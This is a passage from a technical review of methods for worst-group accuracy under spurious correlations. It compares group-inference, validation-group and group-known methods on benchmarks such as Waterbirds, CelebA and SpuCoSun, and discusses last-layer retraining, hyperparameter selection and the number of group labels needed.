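Octadion and colleagues compared this shared threshold with a separate threshold for each group. They tested ERM and four robust methods, including DFR and AFR, on Waterbirds and CelebA with four pretrained networks. Worst-group coverage differed between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with the shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 with separate thresholds. In the CLIP experiment, separate thresholds raised ERM's coverage from 51% to 85% without retraining.

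When groups have to share a threshold, training can achieve a similar result. In the same setting, DFR with one threshold had a worst-group coverage of 85%, about the same as ERM with four. Separate thresholds matter most when a model is already in use or its WGA is still low. Most models in this study had a WGA well below the published scores for the same methods, which left more room for separate thresholds to help.

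Separate thresholds also require group labels for the calibration data and the spurious attribute of each new image. Octadion and colleagues tried predicting the attribute with a classifier, which removes the need to annotate new images but requires the same training labels as a group-known method. With their main score, coverage stayed within two points of its value with true groups in 30 of 34 combinations of method, network and dataset.

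Higher coverage also makes the sets larger. In the CLIP experiment, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. With two classes, a set containing both labels is uninformative, and an average of 1.28 means that at least 28% of the group's sets contain both. With separate thresholds, the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM did in five of the six settings that allowed a comparison.

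## Experiments that change one property of the data

The benchmark datasets differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which property favours which family of methods. A few experiments change only one property, either how quickly a network learns the spurious attribute, how strongly that attribute correlates with the class, or how balanced the groups are in the held-out set.

### How quickly the network learns the attribute

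Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun, in which an artificially generated object covers the middle of a scene. The versions differ only in the variety of these objects. In the fast version, each category has one kind of object: golf balls for sports equipment, watermelons for fruit and vegetables, bagels for baked goods and barrels for containers. In the slow version, each category has three kinds, so sports equipment also includes basketballs and tennis balls. The greater variety makes a category slower to learn, although the network still learns it before the scene. The table shows WGA on both versions:

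| Method | Family | Slow | Fast | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 29.3% | 21.9% | +7.4 |
| JTT | inference | 55.8% | 63.5% | −7.7 |
| SPARE | inference | 62.2% | 66.3% | −4.1 |
| EIIL | inference | 65.9% | 64.4% | +1.5 |
| SSA | validation | 68.7% | 66.0% | +2.7 |
| DFR | validation | 67.3% | 68.2% | −0.9 |
| Group DRO | known | 65.5% | 64.7% | +0.8 |
| Group balancing | known | 69.9% | 64.4% | +5.5 |
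| PDE | known | 67.6% | 66.0% | +1.6 |

The slow attribute harms ERM less than the fast one does but is harder for group inference to correct. Group-inference methods average 61.3% on the slow version and 64.7% on the fast one, compared with 68.0% and 67.1% for validation-group methods and 67.7% and 65.0% for group-known methods. Group-known methods therefore lead group inference by 6.4 points on the slow version but by only 0.3 on the fast one. Without group balancing, whose score on the slow version may be a copying error, the leads are about 5 points and 0.6 points.

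Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to minority examples that the methods assign to the majority group. When the network learns the object slowly, its early predictions also draw on the scene. It then classifies some minority images correctly, so methods that infer groups from early behaviour place those images in the majority group. A larger share of minority examples did end up in the inferred majority groups on the slow version.

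When SPARE places minority images in a much larger majority cluster, it rarely samples them. As a simplified example, suppose a class has 6,918 majority images and 105 minority images, and SPARE forms two clusters that it samples equally often. If the clusters match the groups, the 105 minority images together receive half of the draws. If 52 of them land in the majority cluster, those 52 receive less than 0.4% of the draws, and the final model learns about the minority almost entirely from the other 53. The misplaced images are probably also the most useful ones, because the network recognised their scenes early.

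EIIL is the exception, scoring 65.9% on the slow version, slightly above group DRO's 65.5%. The 1.5-point difference between EIIL's two scores is within the variation between seeds. EIIL is only 1.7 points behind PDE, although Joshi and colleagues write that it falls far behind group-known methods such as PDE. EIIL may be stable because it uses the reference model's confidence, which can be lower for a minority image even when the model classifies it correctly. JTT uses only the model's errors and loses the most accuracy.

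The best group-inference score is nearly the same on both versions, with SPARE reaching 66.3% on the fast one and EIIL 65.9% on the slow one. A slow attribute is therefore a problem for particular inference methods more than for group inference as a whole, provided that someone can tell which method to use, as group-labelled validation data made possible in this experiment.

The validation set also gives the validation-group methods an advantage unrelated to learning speed. The figure of 28,092 training images is almost certainly a total, because Joshi and colleagues also list it alongside the total of 42,000 for SpuCoAnimals. If so, each class has about 7,023 images, with 35 in each minority group.

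The SpuCoSun validation set has 1,612 images spread evenly over 16 groups, or about 100 per group, so DFR can refit the last layer on nearly three times as many examples of each minority group as a group-known method has in the training set. If the validation set had the same group proportions as the training set, it would contain about two images per minority group, and the small lead of the validation-group family might disappear.

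### Complexity and correlation strength

SpuCoSun offers only two learning speeds at one correlation strength. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses artificial data in which the spurious feature's complexity and its correlation with the class can be set separately. (AFR's first author is a different Qiu.) Each input is a list whose entries are +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of some entries, the spurious feature is a function of others, and the two agree in a chosen share $\lambda$ of the examples.

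In one version, each feature is a parity, meaning the product of its entries, and parities with more entries are harder to learn. Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a continuous supply of new examples and counted the epochs until its predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature. On group-balanced data, that correlation corresponds to 97.5% accuracy.

Simpler spurious features delayed learning of the core feature, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature had a noticeable effect. Correlation strength mattered little up to a threshold, beyond which the time needed to learn the core feature rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because the spurious feature produces a larger gradient than the core feature early in training only if the correlation is strong enough, and because the spurious feature is also hard to unlearn at high correlations.

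Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, because it kept receiving new examples. With limited data, the delay in learning the core feature lowered final accuracy. This fits DFR's lower WGA on coloured digits at correlations of 99.5% and above.

In another version, the features are staircase functions, which combine parities of increasing length. The network learns the short parities first and builds the longer ones on them, so it learns parts of both features at the same time, with no early period in which it relies on the spurious feature alone. Qiu and colleagues show that methods such as JTT, which depend on such a period, can fail completely on these data. They consider staircase functions more realistic than parities because the training curves look more like those of real datasets.

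JTT relies on an early model being more biased than the final one. This assumption fails on CivilComments, a real dataset, where LaBonte and colleagues found that ERM's worst-group accuracy falls as training continues. SELF can still work in this case because it uses disagreement between the two models, whichever is more biased.

Last-layer retraining doesn't depend on the order of learning either. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, separate sets of neurons represented the core and spurious features. The spurious neurons still represented the spurious feature after the network had learned the core feature, and retraining the last layer on balanced data improved robustness mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious neurons.

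There is less evidence on how correlation strength affects each family. In the synthetic data of Lin and colleagues, EIIL improved as the spurious feature became more dominant, whereas DFR declined on the coloured digits. A stronger correlation may therefore make the groups easier to infer but worsen the network's core features. However, the two experiments used different data, and neither tested all three families.

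*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) covers more methods but only compares existing datasets. It gives each benchmark a score, $K$, for how much of its difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. Group DRO, resampling, reweighting and CRT had high and stable WGA across benchmarks, and for the stable methods $K$ accounted for much of the remaining variation. The benchmarks also differ in size, classes and type of data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the correlation.

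### The "free lunch" in last-layer retraining

LaBonte and colleagues asked in 2023 whether DFR needs group-balanced held-out data. They trained a network on 95% of the training set and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both stages but never the groups. They used no group labels even for tuning. The table compares the WGA of this procedure with that of class-balanced ERM on the whole training set:

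| Training procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all the data | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| ERM on 95%, last layer on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

They called this a "free lunch" because the gains on CelebA and CivilComments required no additional data or labels. They also counted Waterbirds as a success, but WGA did not improve there in these numbers, and it fell on MultiNLI. The gains were puzzling because both parts of the training set have the same group imbalance.

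Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why retraining the last layer on held-out data improves worst-group accuracy (WGA). In neural collapse, long training pulls the features of each class towards their mean, which mostly reflects the majority group. The features of held-out examples do not collapse, so a layer fitted to them might find a fairer boundary. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which some theory links to higher WGA.

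To test the first part, they measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ describes how much features vary within a class, and $\Sigma_R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of a matrix that describes how much the class means differ. Complete collapse gives a value of zero. On all four datasets, the value stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and it was of similar size on training and held-out data.

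The second part of the hypothesis failed too. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary. A group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. In both sets, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1 (perfect balance), keeping the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes balanced. For a fair comparison, they also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out examples.

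Last-layer retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When the held-out set's ratio was lower, retraining did worse than ERM. A network with a retrained last layer had about the same WGA as one trained with ERM on data with the held-out set's group ratio, and this match was clearest on CivilComments. Average accuracy hardly changed. A transformer showed the same pattern as the ResNet-50 on both image datasets.

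Hill and colleagues summarise the agreement by correlating the WGA of ERM with that of retraining across the five group ratios they tested. They give five coefficients for each dataset:

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| CelebA | 0.74 | 0.35 to 0.93 |
| CivilComments | 0.997 | 0.995 to 0.999 |
| MultiNLI | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

The support is strong on Waterbirds and CivilComments but weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI. With only five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. One of the five coefficients for CelebA does, and none of those for MultiNLI do. In *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, a thesis that draws on the same experiments, co-author Zhang (2025) gives a correlation above 0.99 for CelebA, which contradicts the paper's figures.

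MultiNLI departs from the pattern in another way, because WGA falls as the ratio approaches 1. Hill and colleagues attribute this to the best mixture for this dataset containing more majority than minority examples. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' earlier finding that exact balancing works poorly on MultiNLI.

A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the balance adds. LaBonte and colleagues had measured this in an experiment that began with a group-balanced held-out set and removed part of the worst group. They replaced the removed examples with others from the same class, so the total and the class balance stayed the same. On CelebA, for instance, the balanced set had 92 people per group. Keeping 25% of the worst group left 23 blond men and raised the number of blond women to 161. WGA changed as follows:

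| Share of the worst group kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without retraining | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

Group balance strongly affects worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, varying it over the whole range changes worst-group accuracy by a point or less, which is smaller than the variation between runs. Nearly all of the improvement over ERM on CivilComments is already present at 2.5%, so it must come mainly from balancing the classes.

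The first minority-group examples added raise worst-group accuracy (WGA) the most. On CelebA, increasing the number of blond men from about 2 to 23 raised WGA by 17 points, and adding another 69 raised it by 10.5 more. LaBonte and colleagues write that the first 25% of the worst group brings an average of 67% of the total gain over ERM. Their detailed results give 56% of the gain at 25% and 67% at 37.5%, but partial balance still achieves much of the gain.

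### What remains of the free lunch

If balance is what matters, retraining on data with the same imbalance should not help. Hill and colleagues confirmed this on the four standard datasets, where last-layer retraining without class balancing in either stage was never better than ERM and sometimes worse.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. The 2023 experiment balanced the classes by resampling, and they later found that this lowers WGA on both datasets when the whole network is trained for a long time. There were signs of this in the 2023 results, where class balancing lowered ERM's WGA on CivilComments from 63.8% to 60.2%. Retraining one layer on fixed features avoids this drop, so it reaches roughly the WGA that ERM would achieve with a better balancing method.

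Three combinations of balancing methods in the two stages, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, still beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation. But Hill and colleagues tested 16 combinations per dataset with three seeds each, so a few such results could be due to chance.

Class-balanced retraining is still useful when group labels are missing. In a separate experiment, LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, with no balancing, with balanced classes, or with balanced groups as in DFR. The second column of the table, calculated from the group sizes, shows how much of the class-balanced data belongs to the smallest group:

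| Dataset | Smallest group after class balancing | Equal share | WGA, no balancing | WGA, balanced classes | WGA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25% | 25% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 3.0% | 25% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 18.6% | 25% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 16.7% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

These shares explain where class labels can replace group labels. On Waterbirds, the two methods are equivalent. On CivilComments, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups. On CelebA, blond men remain rare among blond people even after class balancing, and DFR leads by 13.3 points. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so balancing them changes nothing.

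LaBonte and colleagues also varied which of the two stages used class balancing:

| Stage with balanced classes | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.4% | 54.7% |
| ERM only | 41.9% | 57.6% |
| Last layer only | 71.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 73.7% | 80.4% |

Balancing the classes in the data used to train the last layer raised WGA by more than 20 points on both datasets, while balancing them for ERM changed it by less than four points in either direction. The experiment balanced classes rather than groups, but it supports the idea behind validation-group methods that balanced data are most useful in the last layer. A practitioner can therefore apply the correction to an existing network without retraining all of it.

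### Where balance is not the whole explanation

Hill and colleagues extend their explanation to AFR, which reweights the held-out data towards group balance without using group labels. When its parameter $\gamma$ is zero, AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. They conclude that DFR, which balances the groups exactly, probably sets an upper limit for last-layer retraining without group labels.

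SELF's results fit this explanation less well. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues compared a version of SELF that selects misclassified examples with one that selects examples on which the early and final networks disagree. Blond men made up 25% of the first selection, an equal share among the four groups, but only 2% of the second. WGA was nearly the same, at 83.0% and 83.9%.

On CivilComments, finetuning on the misclassified selection gave a WGA of 62.7%, compared with 79.1% for the disagreements, even though the misclassified selection had more worst-group examples. Toxic comments that mention an identity made up 51% of the misclassified selection and 24% of the disagreements. The misclassified comments were so difficult that the finetuned layer still got more than 99% of them wrong. Many may be mislabelled or ambiguous, so a selection with many minority examples can still be poor training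 data.

SELF also adjusts the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one, and LaBonte and colleagues tuned it on validation data with group labels. Either difference from DFR could affect the comparison. With randomly selected held-out examples, SELF still reached 80.2% on CelebA, compared with 73.7% for class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set. Random selection doesn't favour blond men, so the gain probably comes from adjusting the existing layer or from the tuning, although the results varied by more than six points between runs.

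MultiNLI may be an exception to the upper limit. SELF reached 73.3% on this dataset when it selected the early network's mistakes, compared with 70.8% for DFR in the same experiments. The worst groups made up 20% of that selection, while exact balance would require 33%. This is consistent with the finding that exact balance is not the best mixture for MultiNLI.

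## How hyperparameters are chosen and how that changes the comparison

Almost every score above comes from a model that researchers chose for its WGA on group-labeled validation data. They train one model for each combination of settings, measure each model's accuracy on every validation group, and keep the model whose lowest group accuracy is highest. For JTT, Liu and colleagues chose four settings this way: the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the number of epochs $T$ for the first network, and the factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by which they repeat the training examples that network misclassifies.

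This procedure lets validation group labels affect the groups that a group-inference method infers, even though the labels never enter a training loss. In JTT, the labels are used to choose $T$, which determines which examples the first network misclassifies and JTT then treats as the minority. On Waterbirds, JTT's WGA was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. In the UCLA benchmark, the best value was 60 epochs on Waterbirds but one epoch on CelebA.

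Liu and colleagues measured how much three methods depend on this information by tuning them on average accuracy instead. The table shows the resulting WGA on test data:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on WGA | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

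Tuning on average accuracy typically selected a weaker weight penalty and longer training, which let a network memorize the exceptions. All six of these scores are below ERM's 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison favours ERM because Liu and colleagues tuned it on WGA. But JTT's scores are also close to the 60.0% and 41.1% that ERM reached when Sagawa and colleagues trained it to convergence, so most of JTT's advantage seems to depend on using group labels in tuning.

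Some papers apply the same selection rule to every method. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how a group-inference method would perform for someone who has no group labels.

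### Sensitivity to the settings

Joshi and colleagues compared the best and worst settings within the ranges recommended for each method. On every dataset, the WGA with the worst settings was at most 30% of the WGA with the best, so if the best were 80%, the worst would be 24% or less. The difference was larger on the datasets with more groups or classes.

These figures exaggerate the practical risk, because a practitioner could reject some of the worst settings without any group labels, such as a learning rate so low that accuracy is poor on every group. The results of Liu and colleagues better indicate how much WGA falls when group labels are missing. When tuned on average accuracy, JTT kept 72% of its best WGA on Waterbirds and 50% on CelebA.

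Tuning can also change how hard a dataset appears. In *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, Zhiheng Li and colleagues reported that methods which reduced reliance on one spurious attribute in UrbanCars often increased reliance on the other, and that all of them had low WGA. Retuning by Joshi and colleagues raised these scores by 23 points on average, and by as much as 37 points for one method. Poor tuning therefore explains much of the low accuracy, although UrbanCars remains harder than Waterbirds.

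Methods with few hyperparameters are easier to tune. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that validation scores on the Follicles dataset did not reliably predict test scores, even with true labels for the spurious attribute. When the labels came from SpRAy, an automated tool for finding spurious features, selecting a model by validation score was little better than choosing one at random. Group DRO and DFR were less affected because they did not need an extensive hyperparameter search.

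Refitting the last layer can also make the choice of network less important. On Waterbirds, it almost eliminated the differences between the first stages that Wang and colleagues tested for ProME. On CelebA, the choice still mattered. One saved network reached a WGA of 86.9% after refitting, while choosing among several refitted networks gave 89.3% or 89.9%, depending on how the researchers picked the candidates. But ProME ranks each refitted layer on the same validation data it used to fit the layer, so the ranking may partly favor layers that overfit. DFR avoids this by tuning on a separate half of the validation set.

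### Tuning cost and a cheaper score

Joshi and colleagues found that tuning group-inference methods takes about 100 times as much compute as tuning the others. Each change to the inference stage requires inferring the groups again and then training a new final model before measuring worst-group accuracy.

In their search grid for EIIL on SpuCoAnimals, nearly all the training epochs go to the final models. Five settings with two values each control the inference stage, giving 32 combinations, and two more two-valued settings control the final model, giving four. A full search therefore trains $32 \times 4 = 128$ final models for 100 epochs each, or 12,800 epochs. The reference models train for one or two epochs each, which adds at most 64 epochs.

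The cheaper alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose is to score the inferred groups directly. They treat inference as a classification task in which the method must decide whether each validation example belongs to the majority or the minority of its class:

- For JTT, the first network's errors on the validation set are the inferred minority.
- For EIIL, the method divides the validation set in two without indicating which part is the majority. Joshi and colleagues try both assignments and keep the more accurate one.
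- For SPARE, they try each cluster in a class as the majority, merge the others into the minority, and again keep the most accurate assignment.

With this score, a practitioner could compare EIIL's 32 inference settings first and train final models only for the best one, which would take about 460 epochs instead of 12,800. On UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, more accurate inference correlated with higher test WGA, though more weakly for SPARE.

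An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps explain why this works. They replaced each example in JTT's error set on Waterbirds with a random example from the same group, and WGA fell by only 0.7 points. The mix of groups in the error set, which the proxy score measures, therefore matters much more than the particular examples.

The score reduces computation but not annotation, because it needs the same group-labelled validation set. The right measure depends on how balanced that set is. On the unbalanced validation set of SpuCoAnimals, a method that assigns every image to the majority is 95% accurate but finds no minority images. Joshi and colleagues found precision on the minority more informative there, and accuracy more informative on the balanced validation sets. Merging all the minority groups of a class also hides whether SPARE has separated them from one another, which may be one reason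 the correlation is weaker for SPARE.

Less accurate group inference can produce a better model. JTT's error set on Waterbirds contains many waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation but belong to the rarer class. A score based on inference accuracy counts them as mistakes, but when Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

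### Sampling error in validation WGA

Choosing by WGA requires enough validation examples in the smallest group. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, the standard error of its accuracy measured on $n$ examples is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives this error, and two of its consequences, for a model with a true accuracy of $p = 85\%$. The third column gives the chance of choosing a model with a true accuracy of 75% over this one, with ties broken by a coin toss. The last column gives the average score of the highest-scoring of 16 models that all have a true accuracy of 85%.

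| Examples in the group | Standard error | Chance of choosing the worse model | Apparent accuracy of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 3.1 points | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 8.0 points | 21% | 97% |
| 2 | 25.2 points | 42% | 100% |

With 133 examples, as in the smallest validation groups of Waterbirds, selection can reliably detect a ten-point difference. With 20, it picks the worse model about one time in five. With two, a model can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, and the choice is close to random. These calculations treat the models' errors as independent, but real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so selection should work somewhat better than the table shows.

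The last column shows why, after a search, a validation score is a poor estimate of final accuracy. The more settings a researcher tries, the more likely one is to look good by chance. Group-inference methods have some of the largest grids, so searching them thoroughly also requires more labelled examples.

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller validation sets. On Waterbirds, WGA was 86.7% with the full set, 84.0% with a fifth of it, 86.9% with a tenth and 76.0% with a twentieth. The smallest set had about 60 images, including only about seven of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, WGA stayed between 81.1% and 82.2% at every size, even though a twentieth of that validation set contains only about nine blond men. With so few examples, the result depends partly on luck and partly on how much the candidate models differ.

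*SpurCon* (2026), which introduces a training method for medical images, runs each promising setting with several random seeds and selects the setting with the highest mean WGA minus one standard deviation. This penalizes settings whose results vary between training runs. But every run uses the same validation images, so averaging over seeds doesn't correct for an unrepresentative validation set.

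Another option when data are scarce is to tune on overall loss instead of worst-group loss. In simulations with 260 training points per run, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning on worst-group loss could be unreliable and that overall loss was often safer. With more data, tuning on worst-group loss did improve the worst group's results. The simulations concern learning with many groups in general, so they don't show which loss is better to tune on when a strong spurious correlation makes overall loss misleading.

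### Selection by class accuracy

Without group labels, a practitioner can still measure the accuracy of each class. Yang and colleagues tested this in the MIT benchmark by choosing when to stop training. For many methods on each of six datasets, they compared the WGA at the stopping point that each criterion selected with the best WGA an oracle could have selected. The table shows the average loss in percentage points:

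| Dataset | Class imbalance | Chosen by worst-class accuracy | Chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | no | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | no | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of the six selection criteria on average. Balanced accuracy lost 2.7 points. Most of worst-class accuracy's advantage over overall accuracy comes from the four datasets with class imbalance, where using it instead of overall accuracy reduces the average loss from 20.8 points to 2.2. On the other two datasets, the average loss falls only from 3.5 points to 1.2.

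The reason is that a class's accuracy is a weighted average over its groups:

$$\text{Acc}_y = \sum_a \frac{n_{y,a}}{n_y}\,\text{Acc}_{y,a}$$

where $n_{y,a}$ is the number of validation examples with class $y$ and attribute $a$, and $n_y$ is the size of the class. When one class is rare, models tend to predict it too seldom, which lowers the accuracy of all its groups. A stopping point that corrects this raises both worst-class accuracy and WGA.

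If the classes are equal in size and the groups within them differ, worst-class accuracy can select the wrong model. Suppose that each of two classes has 95% of its validation examples in a majority group and 5% in a minority group:

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |
| B | 94% | 85% | 93.6% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy picks model A, whose WGA is less than half that of model B. In SpuCoSun, the problem would be worse if the validation set had the same proportions as the training set. Each minority group would make up 0.5% of its class, so a model could misclassify the whole group and lose only half a percentage point of class accuracy.

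Averages over many methods can also hide large losses for individual methods. Yang and colleagues report an average loss of less than two points when models are selected by worst-class accuracy instead of WGA. In the same benchmark, JTT, which uses group labels only for selection, lost 17.7 points on CelebA and 13.3 on CivilComments. It lost nothing on Waterbirds, probably because the validation set splits each class evenly between groups, so the minority group counts for half of its class's accuracy.

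The even split can also make overall accuracy a good selection criterion. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces POTER, a method that normally uses a group-labelled reference set. On Waterbirds, its WGA was 90.9% with group labels and 89.3% in a version that ignored them and selected models by mean validation accuracy. The paper attributes this result to a validation set that resembles the test distribution, so it may not carry over to a validation set drawn at random from the training data. The result is compatible with JTT's 62.5% WGA after tuning on average accuracy, because Liu and colleagues report averages weighted by the training proportions and probably tuned on the same weighted average.

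### Criteria for the fully unlabelled setting

The remaining option is to infer groups in the validation data as well, as XRM does. In published results that Wang and colleagues collected, XRM with group DRO averages 83.1% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Four methods that use validation group labels only for selection average between 76.3% and 82.1%, and DFR averages 83.8%. The protocols differ, which may favour XRM on CivilComments, where group DRO with human labels reached 73.8% in XRM's experiments but 70.0% in the collected results.

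Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use one fixed network to replace group labels in both training and selection. Their method, uLA, has four steps:

1. Train a base network on the training images without class labels, using self-supervised learning. The network learns features by solving tasks built from the images themselves, such as matching two altered copies of the same image.
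2. Freeze this network and fit a linear layer on top to predict the class. Its predictions stand in for the spurious attribute.
3. Finetune a copy of the base network with logit adjustment, which corrects for how often each class occurs with each of these predictions.
4. Use the same predictions to compute a validation score, which determines the hyperparameters and the stopping point.

If the attribute $a$ were known, logit adjustment would train the network's class scores $h_\theta(x)_y$ through the model

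$$p_\theta(y \mid x, a) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \log \hat{p}(y \mid a)\big)$$

where $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the frequency of class $y$ among training examples with attribute $a$. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land by 3,498 to 56, so the added term favours "landbird" by $\log(3498/56) \approx 4.1$. To classify a waterbird on land correctly during training, the network must score "waterbird" more than 4.1 higher than "landbird". The added term already accounts for what the background reveals about the class, so the network gains little by learning it again. At test time, uLA drops the term and uses only the network's own scores.

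Tsirigotis and colleagues also tested training sets with some groups missing. They used photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The network had to recognise the object's shape, but the training set left out certain combinations of shape and colour. uLA was the only method that consistently improved on ERM. Unlike reweighting, logit adjustment can still help when groups are missing, because it discourages the network from using colour in the combinations that are present. On other tasks, uLA matched or beat methods that used group labels for selection.

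The method assumes that a linear layer on self-supervised features is too simple to fit the exceptions and will rely on the spurious attribute. If the layer learns the core feature, step 3 corrects for the wrong feature. The validation score depends on the same predictions, so it would not reveal the mistake.

The substitute for WGA that Garg and colleagues use with their neural classification trees, called pseudo-worst-group accuracy, also relies on the model's own predictions. To keep the set of validation examples in each branch large, they always use the branches from the second round, even for deeper trees. They also allow for sampling error when deciding whether another round helps. If $p^\star$ is the best score so far and $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the size of the worst set, they accept a deeper tree only if its score is at least

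$$p^\star - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

With a best score of 82% and 100 examples in the worst set, the tolerance is 7.5 points. Without the tolerance, chance differences could end the search too early.

The score is better for ranking models than for estimating their WGA. After the second round on CelebA, it averaged 70.2%, while the true test WGA was 86.1%. One reason is that all examples in a predicted branch have the same predicted class, so the branch's accuracy is its precision. When one class is rare, misrouting a small share of the common class can sharply lower that precision, even if the model classifies most of the rare class correctly. Garg and colleagues say severe class imbalance can make the method fail. They also warn that the score may fall faster than true WGA and stop the tree's growth too early.

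## Tests with few or wrong group labels

The Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets have 1,199 and 19,867 images, all with reliable group labels. Someone starting a new project may be able to annotate only a few dozen images, or may have to use labels that are often wrong.

### Shrinking the labelled set

SSA and PG-DRO, which use the labelled examples to train a predictor of the spurious attribute, lose little accuracy when the labelled set shrinks. Nam and colleagues tested SSA on fractions of the validation set, and Ghosal and Li did the same for PG-DRO. The table gives WGA:

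| Share of validation labels | SSA, Waterbirds | PG-DRO, Waterbirds | SSA, CelebA | PG-DRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 88.9% | not tested | 88.9% | not tested |
| 10% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 89.4% |

With a tenth of the group labels, neither SSA nor PG-DRO falls more than 0.7 points below its full-label result. With a twentieth, SSA loses 1.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA, while PG-DRO loses 1.8 and 0.6. JTT, which uses the labels only for tuning, loses 10.7 points on Waterbirds with the same number of labels.

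These budgets leave very few minority examples. With the 10% budget on Waterbirds, SSA's predictor trained on 58 labelled images, six of them from the rarest group. With the 5% budget on CelebA, the labelled set had eight blond men, and SSA used half of them to check the predictor rather than train it. So few examples can be enough because the spurious attribute is usually easy to learn.

On text, SSA with group labels for 5% of the validation set reached a WGA of 76.5% on MultiNLI and 69.5% on CivilComments, each within half a point of the full-label result. But 5% of the MultiNLI validation set is still 4,123 sentence pairs, with about 31 from the smallest group.

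Ghosal and Li emphasise that PG-DRO reached 89.4% WGA on CelebA with 988 labelled images, compared with 88.7% for group DRO with labels on all 182,637 training and validation images. This is good evidence that the two are about equal, but not that PG-DRO is better. The test set has 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, the gap is about one image. The gap is also smaller than the standard deviation of group DRO's WGA across runs, which was 1.5 points.

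### How accurate the inferred groups need to be

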